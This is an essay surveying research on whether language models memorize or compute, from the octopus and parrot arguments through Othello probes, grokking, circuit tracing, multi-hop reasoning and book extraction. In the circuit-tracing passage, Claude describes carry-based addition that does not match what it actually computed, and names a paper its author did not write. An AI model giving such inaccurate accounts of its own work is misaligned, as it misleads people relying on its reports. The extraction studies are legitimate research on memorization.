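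At first this works, because most of the messages are chat about the day, and a reply only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O cannot build one, since it does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to. But the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B used to reply "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A is satisfied, because she supplies all the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks, and she asks how to make a weapon. O fails because the old messages contain no suitable reply.

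Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear prompt, and one of its five replies began by advising the victim to take one stick and punch the bear. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. The claim about pure LMs was wrong, since GPT-3, a larger model of the same kind, almost always added two-digit numbers correctly.

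The mistake doesn't necessarily defeat the argument about coconuts, because sums have a structure that a system can recover from written examples, whereas a description of a coconut doesn't give the octopus any contact with one. But it does suggest that text carries more than Bender and Koller allowed. They discuss a similar case, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub and then asked to run a program. Colleagues pointed out that such code includes tests, which state what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could get some meaning from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. That condition looks too strong. A network trained to predict the text of a test is penalized whenever it gets the expected output wrong, whether or not anyone has told it what a test is.

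### What neither paper claims

Neither paper describes a model that looks up stored answers. Bender and Koller do consider the idea when they ask whether O, given unlimited text, could keep up the pretence without learning meaning. They reply that people always have new things to say, so O would have to "memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs", which they treat as impossible. Such a system would be Block's machine without the time limit.

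The octopus recombines B's phrases, reusing them wherever the words look similar. Its failure with the bear is a prediction that recombination has limits. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) plainly describes language models as recombining text. It treats exact copying as a separate problem, warning that people can extract personal information from large models, and more easily from larger ones.

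After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people used "stochastic parrot" as a judgment of AI in general. Lin counts it among the phrases that became folk theories once people applied them beyond their original scope. Two other phrases from 2023 sound more like descriptions of lookup.

### A blurry JPEG

Science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023) begins with a photocopying error. In 2013, a German construction company copied a floor plan showing rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy labelled all three 14.13. To save space, the photocopier stored a single image for patches that looked alike, and it had treated the three labels as alike. The wrong labels were sharp, so readers did not get the warning that blurry ones would have given.

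Chiang asks us to imagine squeezing the whole web into a hundredth of its size by keeping only statistical regularities. Nobody could then search it for an exact quotation, "because the words aren't what's being stored". The program would return the gist in fresh wording and make things up where the compression had lost the details. So the essay gives an unusually careful account of recombination and contradicts literal lookup, although its title suggests a stored copy. Chiang also argues that GPT-3's correct sums were not "simple memorization", since few web pages contain "245 + 821". But its accuracy fell to ten per cent on five-digit numbers, apparently because it did not carry the 1, and he concludes that it had only a superficial approximation of arithmetic.

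He also noted that the best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the rules and store a calculator, which can do sums that are not in the file. Good enough compression therefore becomes something other than storage. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a reply on a blog about the theory of computation, proposed treating everything people have written as one random sample of what they could have written, and removing the randomness as a juice factory removes water. Adding fresh randomness then gives new text of the same kind instead of a poor copy of the old.

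Chiang proposed his own test of the analogy. He said it would stop applying once models produced text as good as their training text, and he suggested watching whether companies would train new models on that output. Companies now do so routinely, though they filter the text first, so the results have at least begun to count against the analogy.

### Approximate retrieval

In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning at Arizona State University, called language models "n-gram models on steroids" and described what they do as "universal approximate retrieval". He meant that a model guesses a plausible completion from memory and pattern-finding, without searching for a plan that provably works. Although the phrase sounds like literal lookup, he has also said that language models do not index and retrieve as a database does. His claim is also about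 recombination, and he had a way to test it.

His group gave models puzzles that required rearranging stacked blocks through a series of legal moves. GPT-4 solved about 30 per cent. The researchers then disguised the names of the actions and objects but kept the logic the same, so that a remembered solution would no longer look relevant. GPT-4's score fell sharply, while ordinary planning software was unaffected. The test is reasonable, but a failure has more than one possible explanation, since a system could work out solutions and still rely on familiar names to do so.

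Results have since changed a great deal. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) still held that "approximate retrieval alone" could not solve planning in general. But OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8 per cent of 600 small blocks puzzles, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). It solved 52.8 per cent when the names were disguised and 37.3 per cent when they were randomized.

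In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new and much harder tasks of eight types, some with hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and software checked every plan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and 231 when random strings replaced all the names. The best of three specialized planning programs solved 234. In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognized four of the task types despite the random names, for instance identifying Sokoban, a box-pushing game, from its structure, which may have helped it solve them. On the four types it never identified, it solved 134 tasks with random names and 141 with the original names. By Kambhampati's test, approximate retrieval no longer describes how the best models plan.

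### What word counts can do

N-gram models fit the parrot description almost exactly. To build one, a programmer counts how often each word follows each short sequence of words in a large body of text. To predict the next word, the program looks up the last few words, usually no more than five, and reads off the counts. Such a model really is a table, and it can be useful. Speech recognition programs used n-gram counts to decide that a speaker had probably said "recognize speech" and not "wreck a nice beach". Bender and colleagues mention an English n-gram model with 1.8 trillion entries that helped to translate Arabic.

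The table makes mistakes because it uses only the last few words. After "The keys to the cabinet by the door", the last four words suggest "is", but the right word is "are". Using more words requires a far bigger table, for the same reason that Block's list of conversations is so long, and most plausible sequences of 20 words have never occurred in any training data. A language model that keeps its subject and verb in agreement across a long sentence must be using something other than counts of whole sequences. Bender and Koller accepted that models learn this much grammar but doubted that they learn anything beyond form. They pointed to a reasoning test on which BERT dropped to chance once researchers had balanced out the telltale words. That was good evidence about BERT on that test, but finding out in general what a network has learned requires looking inside it.

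### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this in *Emergent World Representations* using the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colour of many discs, some of which have flipped several times.

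The researchers trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as D3, and the model's vocabulary was the 60 squares on which a player can move. Nobody gave it the rules, the colours or the shape of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 93 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent of the time on new games afterwards.

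To test for memorization, they retrained the model without the quarter of all possible games that begin with the move C5. The new model chose illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time on sequences it had never seen. Some of the resulting positions could have come up in training through a different order of moves, but the training data contained only the moves, not the positions.

Li and colleagues then looked for the state of the board inside the network. They trained a probe, a separate small network that takes in the numbers passing between the layers and predicts whether each square is black, white or empty. The best probe got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. This shows that the trained network contains information about the board, but not that it uses that information.

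So the researchers changed the internal board. They picked one square, adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe read its disc as the other colour, and let the remaining layers finish. The list of moves stayed the same. If the network relied on this internal board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered one, and it did. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, its predictions had an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves, against 2.68 without the adjustment. For 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game contains such a board, so the network had no remembered sequences to stitch together, and the recombination claim is false for this network.

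### How tidy the record is

The probe was a weak point because it was complex enough that it might have computed the board itself from the moves, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A linear probe could hardly do that, since it only takes weighted sums, but Li and colleagues' linear probes misread more than 20 per cent of squares.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found out why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. This is efficient because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players. A linear probe trained to label discs as "mine" or "yours" was right on up to 99.6 per cent of squares. Adding one fixed set of numbers to the network's activations was enough to flip a disc in its record of the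 board, with an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

OthelloGPT seems to find legal moves in two ways. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account, in which the network updates an internal board and then uses it to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often has the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board is correct. Shortcuts may be enough when few squares are empty. But changing the internal board still changed the predicted moves in endgames, which suggests the network uses the board then too.

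Researchers who examined the network's internal workings in 2024 also found evidence that it works out the board with many separate rules, each covering a small area. They could not rule out that it also uses a single compact method, but their best guess was a collection of rules of thumb. Such rules are less impressive than an understanding of Othello and probably leave odd gaps. Applying them is still calculation, because a rule about which discs flip in one corner works in games that nobody has played before.

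Othello is also a very small world, and 20 million games is a lot of training data for it. The experiment shows that training on sequences can produce an internal model of whatever generated them, but not that a chatbot has an equally accurate model of, say, a kitchen.

### Meaning and copying

Some philosophical replies to the parrot picture rely on these results. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as a strong example of a model that tracks a changing state of affairs. It compares the network to a creature that overhears a game and calls out legal moves. In the comparison, someone finds two kinds of seeds next to the creature, laid out like the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the game as the system to be understood and examines whether the network contains an internal model of it.

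A defender of the octopus argument can accept all these findings. The Othello board follows from the list of moves, and a short program can compute it, but no comparable procedure connects the octopus's messages about rope to an actual rope. If meaning requires a link to things outside the text, the findings show only that the network can find structure within its text. Probes cannot settle whether that link is necessary, or whether text written by people who have handled rope already provides some of it, because these are questions about what "meaning" is. Bender and Koller's argument also covers only systems trained purely to predict text. They accepted that images or signals about a speaker's intent could supply some meaning, and developers now train chatbots on human ratings and many of them on pictures.

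The 2021 paper made a stronger claim than the octopus argument needs. It said that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world" because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That may be a reason to deny that a model has communicative intent, but it does not rule out an internal model of a game board, and Li and colleagues found one. Experiments can settle whether a model has an internal model of the world, whatever anyone decides about meaning. They are harder to do on a model that writes ordinary prose, though Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has traced some of the intermediate steps inside one.

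## Addition and two-step questions inside neural networks

Li and colleagues could tell that their Othello network had done more than store games because it made legal moves in games it had never seen. A score on the training data alone can't establish this, as a 2016 experiment with photographs showed.

### Labels drawn at random

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image networks on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs sorted into ten kinds, such as ships and frogs. They then replaced every label with a random one, so that one frog might be labeled a truck and the next a ship, and trained the same networks again. Because the new labels followed no rule, a network could get them right only by storing, in some form, which picture went with which label.

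The networks managed this easily. The results below are for one with 1.6 million weights.

| Labels | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 86% |
| Random | 100% | 10% |

Guessing would also give 10 per cent. A different network reached 95 per cent accuracy on a million pictures with random labels from 1,000 categories. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that networks should have failed to fit the random labels if, as some people had thought, they do well on new pictures because they can only express fairly simple rules.

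Zhang and colleagues also tried randomizing only some of the labels. The networks still learned the whole training set, and their accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. The researchers concluded that each network picked up whatever pattern remained in the data and stored the exceptions by brute force.

Checking whether a neural network has found the right rule is easier with arithmetic than with photographs, because nobody can write down the rule for photographs.

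### Sums that start again at 113

Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again at twelve. Modular addition works the same way with any number in place of twelve. With 113, the sum of 100 and 50 is 37, since 150 is 37 more than 113. The numbers from 0 to 112 give 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible addition problems.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer on a random 30 per cent of the possible sums modulo 113, about 3,830, and tested it on the other 8,939. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 38 comes after 37. A lookup table of the training sums would contain none of the test sums, and a guess would be right one time in 113. Even a table that used the fact that a + b equals b + a would get only about 30 per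 cent of the test sums right.

The network quickly learned the sums in its training data but at first did badly on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) had first reported this delay in *Grokking*, and the title, a science fiction word for thorough understanding, became its name. Their most dramatic case was division with a modulus of 97. The network was almost perfect on its training half in fewer than 1,000 steps, but at step 50,000 it had still only memorized. On the other half, it did barely better than guessing until about 100,000 steps, and it needed almost a million to become nearly perfect.

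The delay depends on how much data the network gets. With plenty of data, it improves on old and new problems together. When Power and colleagues trained a network to combine permutations using close to the minimum amount of data, each percentage point they removed lengthened the wait by 40 to 50 per cent. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y, the network was little more than a lookup table, since it never improved on new problems in the time they allowed, even after training on 95 per cent of all the cases.

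### The method in the weights

Nanda and colleagues worked out what their network did with a sum it had not seen. It turns numbers into rotations.

The first step is a lookup. The network stores a row of values for each of the 113 numbers, and through training, these values have come to contain the cosine and sine of an angle. The angle for a is w × a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 1, the 113 numbers sit evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. At frequency 14, each number is 14 of those positions further around the circle than the one before it.

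Next, the network combines the two angles. It multiplies the stored values and adds the products, following a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar rule gives the sine. Turning by a and then by b is the same as turning by a + b. The count starts again at 113 without an extra step because a full circle ends where it began.

Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). A cosine is highest, at 1, when the angle is zero, which happens when c is the right answer. The network adds up these scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

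At frequency 14, ignoring whole turns, 100 becomes 44/113 of a turn and 50 becomes 22/113, so 100 + 50 becomes 66/113. The candidate 37 also becomes 66/113, so it scores 1. The candidate 45 becomes 65/113, only about three degrees away, and scores 0.998, so the scores barely differ at this frequency. At other frequencies, 45 is much further from the angle of the sum, so adding the scores across frequencies separates the candidates. The totals below weight all five frequencies equally, which is only roughly true of the trained network.

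| Candidate | Score at frequency 14 | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

Among the wrong candidates, 53 and 21 tie for the highest total. The network doesn't need to have been trained on 100 + 50, only on enough other sums to have put 100, 50 and 37 at the right angles.

To check this account, the researchers deleted parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network's errors much worse. Keeping only those five made the network slightly better, cutting the penalty on its predictions by 70 per cent. If the network stored each sum separately in a table, there would be no reason for it to depend on five particular waves.

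### When the method replaced the memorized sums

Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies mattered, so they could measure how much the network relied on them throughout training. They removed those frequencies and tested the network on the sums it had been trained on. If the network had memorized the sums, this would hardly have affected its performance.

Until about pass 1,400, the network memorized its training sums. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied increasingly on rotations, though its accuracy on new sums was still poor, presumably because the memorized part interfered. Over the next 4,600 passes, the memorized part faded and accuracy on new sums rose sharply. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks all the weights. Storing thousands of separate sums takes larger weights than the rotation method does, so the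 shrinking favours rotation. Their networks did not become accurate on new sums without weight decay or something similar. But Power and colleagues' slowest example eventually did without it, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) disputes the idea that the method arrives late. It reports that a simpler type of network already had the right arrangement of angles when it still failed on all new sums. Other networks were trained on sums with so many wrong answers mixed in that their accuracy was 0.4 per cent, but a tidied version built from the angles in their weights scored 95.8 per cent. On this view, training sharpens a method that was there quite early. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports both the delay and the trigonometric method in a network that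 takes in numbers as pictures and draws the answer.

### Tracing a sum in a chatbot

These networks are tiny and do one thing. Language models are much harder to take apart, because a single neuron often has many unrelated jobs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to take apart Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate part of the model, using 30 million units called features, many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "ends in 6". For a given prompt, they graphed which features influenced which others. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in a companion paper.

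Such a graph is a guess about the original model. To test it, the researchers turned the relevant features in Claude down or up and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted. They got a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published the successes. The method does not explain why the model attends to one word instead of another, and Anthropic says it captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. The examples therefore show that certain kinds of step occur in a deployed model, but not how common they are.

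Given the prompt 36 + 59, Claude worked along two paths at once. On one, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" led to a rough total near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to "the sum ends in 5". Claude answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers call the units in the middle "lookup table" features, because they pair particular inputs with a stored result. Claude seems to have memorized the addition table for single digits, as schoolchildren do. That table needs 100 entries, while a table of all sums of two numbers below 100 would need 10,000. The recombination claim doesn't describe this well, because the model chooses the right entry and combines it with a separate estimate to work out the answer.

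When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for that conversation showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do sums separately. So asking a chatbot is not a good way to find out whether it looks up its answers.

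The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, one period began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the feature helped to predict an end at minute 45. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped to predict the year, 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the 6-plus-9 feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which suggests that Claude had not simply memorized the reference.

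### Is the table real?

The stored table may be partly a product of the method used to find it. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation, much as the small network does. In a joint replication by several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method can "shatter" a smooth shape like this into many separate features that each look like a table entry. They also note that a graph shows how a model computes one sum, so finding the model's general method means comparing many graphs.

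More recent work has mostly favoured rotation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model added six and eight to get 14, then converted 14 to February. They had expected it to use a clock with twelve positions, since it does arrange the months in a circle. It did the addition with waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, which suit decimal sums, and it used the same mechanism for other cyclic questions. A wave that repeats every ten numbers records the last digit, so it does the same job as the 6-plus-9 entry.

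Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, on harder sums of three ten-digit numbers. There are more than 10^29 such problems, so the model cannot have stored them all. It writes the answer from left to right, so it has to estimate each carry before it has written the digits to its right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds add up to 5. The tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, and together they make 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds, so the carry is 1 and the first digit is 6. Wen and colleagues found that the model's internal activity tracks this running value, 1.51, as a continuous quantity, and that the model behaves as if it then rounds the value down with a little noise.

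The errors fit this account. They cluster where the running value is close to a whole number, so that a small misjudgment changes the carry, and the resulting digit is typically wrong by one. Missing entries in a stored list would not be expected to produce this pattern. The researchers could also correct many of the mistakes by reading the column total and the running value separately from inside the model and checking them against each other.

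### The state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It could have reached this by way of Texas, or it could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which, together with features for "capital", led to Austin. It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, which looked weaker.

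To test whether the Texas step mattered, the researchers turned down the Texas features and switched on the California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The prompt still said Dallas, but Claude now answered "Sacramento". A stored answer to the original question could not change in that way. The model was using the state as an input to the next step, which also worked for a different state. Both steps still involve retrieving facts, since Claude must have learned that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, but Claude worked out which second fact to retrieve.

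The joint replication also found the Texas step and the shortcut in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. Claude used similar hidden steps on other prompts. In one, the researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to ask about. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the word was not in the prompt, and Claude suggested visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude suggested loss of appetite, which fits a bile duct problem. In another, they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features were active in all three languages, and swapping in features for "hot" made Claude give the opposite of "hot" in each.

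Claude can also plan several words ahead. When it was asked to continue a poem whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line, and it wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers inserted a different planned word at the same point in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their tool may have missed some.

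The case that differs most from a database involves names. A database with no record of a person returns nothing. Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin played, Claude did not know the name and declined to answer. When they switched on the "known answer" features, it named a sport more or less at random. The same thing seems to happen without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write, apparently because it recognized him without knowing his papers.

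### How often the two steps work

Two-step answers are less reliable than the Dallas example suggests. A network has a fixed number of layers, and it can only reach the second fact after the first. In one model trained on such questions, the middle item had appeared by the fifth layer and the second step followed in later layers, according to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). If the middle item appears too late, too few layers remain for the second step.

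Experimenters have tried to rule out shortcuts by teaching models made-up facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o could not combine two newly taught facts, though they could combine a new fact with one they already knew. Zhang and Chen trained transformers on an artificial text for *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), and found that a standard transformer answered almost no two-step questions if the middle item had never appeared in a two-step example. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models of up to 8 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens of ordinary text. Only the largest reached about 50 per cent on a simple two-step question, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. These results are decent evidence that models have a limited ability to combine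 facts internally, at least when the models are smaller.

Larger models do better at two-step questions. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026), Greenblatt tested models on questions they had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. One question was who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. He chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5 per cent of the time.

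| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The two newer models performed this well only when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300, which add no information but give the network more tokens to compute on. Without them, Gemini scored 46 and 18 per cent. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning directly, so he counted any response that included some as wrong, and he says there is a small chance that some reasoning went undetected. On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance.

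In 2023, the researcher Leo Gao guessed that language models would keep struggling to combine facts in this way. He proposed testing this by asking them to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both answered correctly in 128 out of 128 attempts. A model has to have stored uranium's atomic number, 92, and Euler's age at death, 76, but few people can ever have had a reason to write down the sum of the two, 168.

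The limit on steps mostly doesn't apply to models that write out their reasoning. Once a model has written "Texas", that word becomes part of its input, and the model can use all of its layers again to find the capital.

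## Books recovered from language models

A model needs two stored numbers to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death. Some models also store long passages of their training data word for word, and in a few cases whole books. This memorization is the strongest evidence for the belief that AI systems look up stored answers. At least one court, in Germany, has relied on this evidence in a copyright ruling.

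### Passages from GPT-2

Until about 2020, many researchers assumed that large models memorized almost nothing. A model that has memorized its training data should predict that data much better than new text, and GPT-2's prediction error was on average only about 10 per cent lower on its training text than on other text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed that GPT-2 had nevertheless memorized some passages. They generated a lot of text with GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 samples that seemed likely to be memorized, for instance because GPT-2 gave them a much higher probability than another model did. With the help of GPT-2's developers, they found that more than 600 of these were exact copies of training text. The copies included chat logs, computer code, and one person's name, address, email address, and phone and fax numbers.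 Some of the copied text appeared in only one document in the training data.

Six hundred passages is a tiny part of GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text, but the researchers had looked at only a small sample of what the model could write. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested larger models more directly by giving each one the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. By this test, GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, had memorized at least 1 per cent of its training data.

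Larger models memorized more. In a sample that deliberately included many repeated passages, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages a model could complete by 19 percentage points. Models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, and completed often-repeated ones much more reliably. Models also completed more passages when given longer prompts. The 6-billion-weight model completed 33 per cent of the sample from 50 tokens of the original and 65 per cent from 450, so a short prompt can miss text that the model has stored.

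### Memory or a lucky guess

A model can also complete a passage because the passage is easy to guess. Carlini and Lee's group checked this by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection of text. It completed about 6 per cent of the passages, compared with 40 per cent for a model of similar size that had trained on them. Most of the 6 per cent were number sequences, repetitions or stock phrases.

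Researchers can make this comparison more precise by multiplying the probabilities that a model gives to the 50 tokens in a passage. The result is the chance that the model will write exactly that passage. If each token has a probability of 90 per cent, the passage has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. If each has a probability of 50 per cent, the result is about 10^−15. In most prose, several words would fit at many points, so the probability of an unfamiliar passage shrinks quickly as it gets longer.

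*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, with 5,000 from entries that appeared after its training ended. OLMo 2 cannot have memorized the newer passages, so any exact match between its output and them is a guess.

| Text the model had to reproduce | Passages from its training data | Newer passages |
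|---|---|---|
| Next 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| Next 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With 10 tokens, the model correctly guessed unseen text about a quarter as often as it reproduced its training text. With 50 tokens, only one newer passage matched, and it contained text that was probably in the training data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the accepted minimum for claiming that a model has memorized something. The prompt also must not give the answer away. If a user types the first line of a novel and asks a chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot is only copying the prompt.

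### The first Harry Potter book

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of 200 books was stored in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers chose half at random and the other half because they were popular, obscure or involved in a lawsuit against Meta.

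The researchers went through each book in steps of ten characters. At each step they took 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would write the other 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorized if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token. As a check, they ran the same test on four books published after Llama 3.1's training. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, none of the new text came close to the threshold. In one of these books, a novel, no passage of the author's own prose reached even 10^−15.

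The table shows what share of a book lies in passages that a model would complete exactly with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
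| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

All three models were trained on Books3. For 43 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, the largest, Llama 3.1 70B (70 billion weights), would produce the next 37 words or so exactly at least half the time. Given only the book's opening words and, later, the chapter numbers, it wrote out nearly all 304 pages. On a scale where 1 means identical, the copy scored 0.992, and most of the differences were in formatting or spelling, such as "Mom" for "Mum". For this book and this model, literal lookup is close to the truth, although the model has stored the continuation of a text rather than the answer to a question.

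It had also memorized George Orwell's *1984* almost completely. But for most of the 200 books the share was below 2 per cent, even counting every passage above the 0.1 per cent threshold, and for random passages from all of Books3 it was about 0.6 per cent. Fame explains part of the difference, since people copy and quote popular books online, but not all of it. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized about 4 and 6 per cent. The share also depends on the length of the prompt. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, it rose from about 12.5 per cent to nearly 80 per cent when the prompts were 800 tokens long instead of 50.

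The 0.1 per cent threshold is cautious and misses a good deal of memorized text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* sets a separate threshold for each book by pairing it with a newer book by the same author. The threshold is the highest probability the model gave to any passage in the newer book, since it could reach that probability without memorizing anything. For Llama 3.1 70B, this was between 10^−27 and 10^−21. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

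But a user could never get most of this text out. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10^−21, they would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand a second. The researchers calculated that with 100,000 attempts per passage, the model would reproduce only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly. A database returns an entry every time someone asks for it, whereas much of this novel has only changed the model's probabilities, by a measurable amount too small for readers to notice.

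### Commercial models

Companies that sell access to their models train them not to recite copyrighted books and often add filters, so results for downloadable models may not apply to these commercial models. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched a book almost exactly. These are their results for the first Harry Potter book.

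| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

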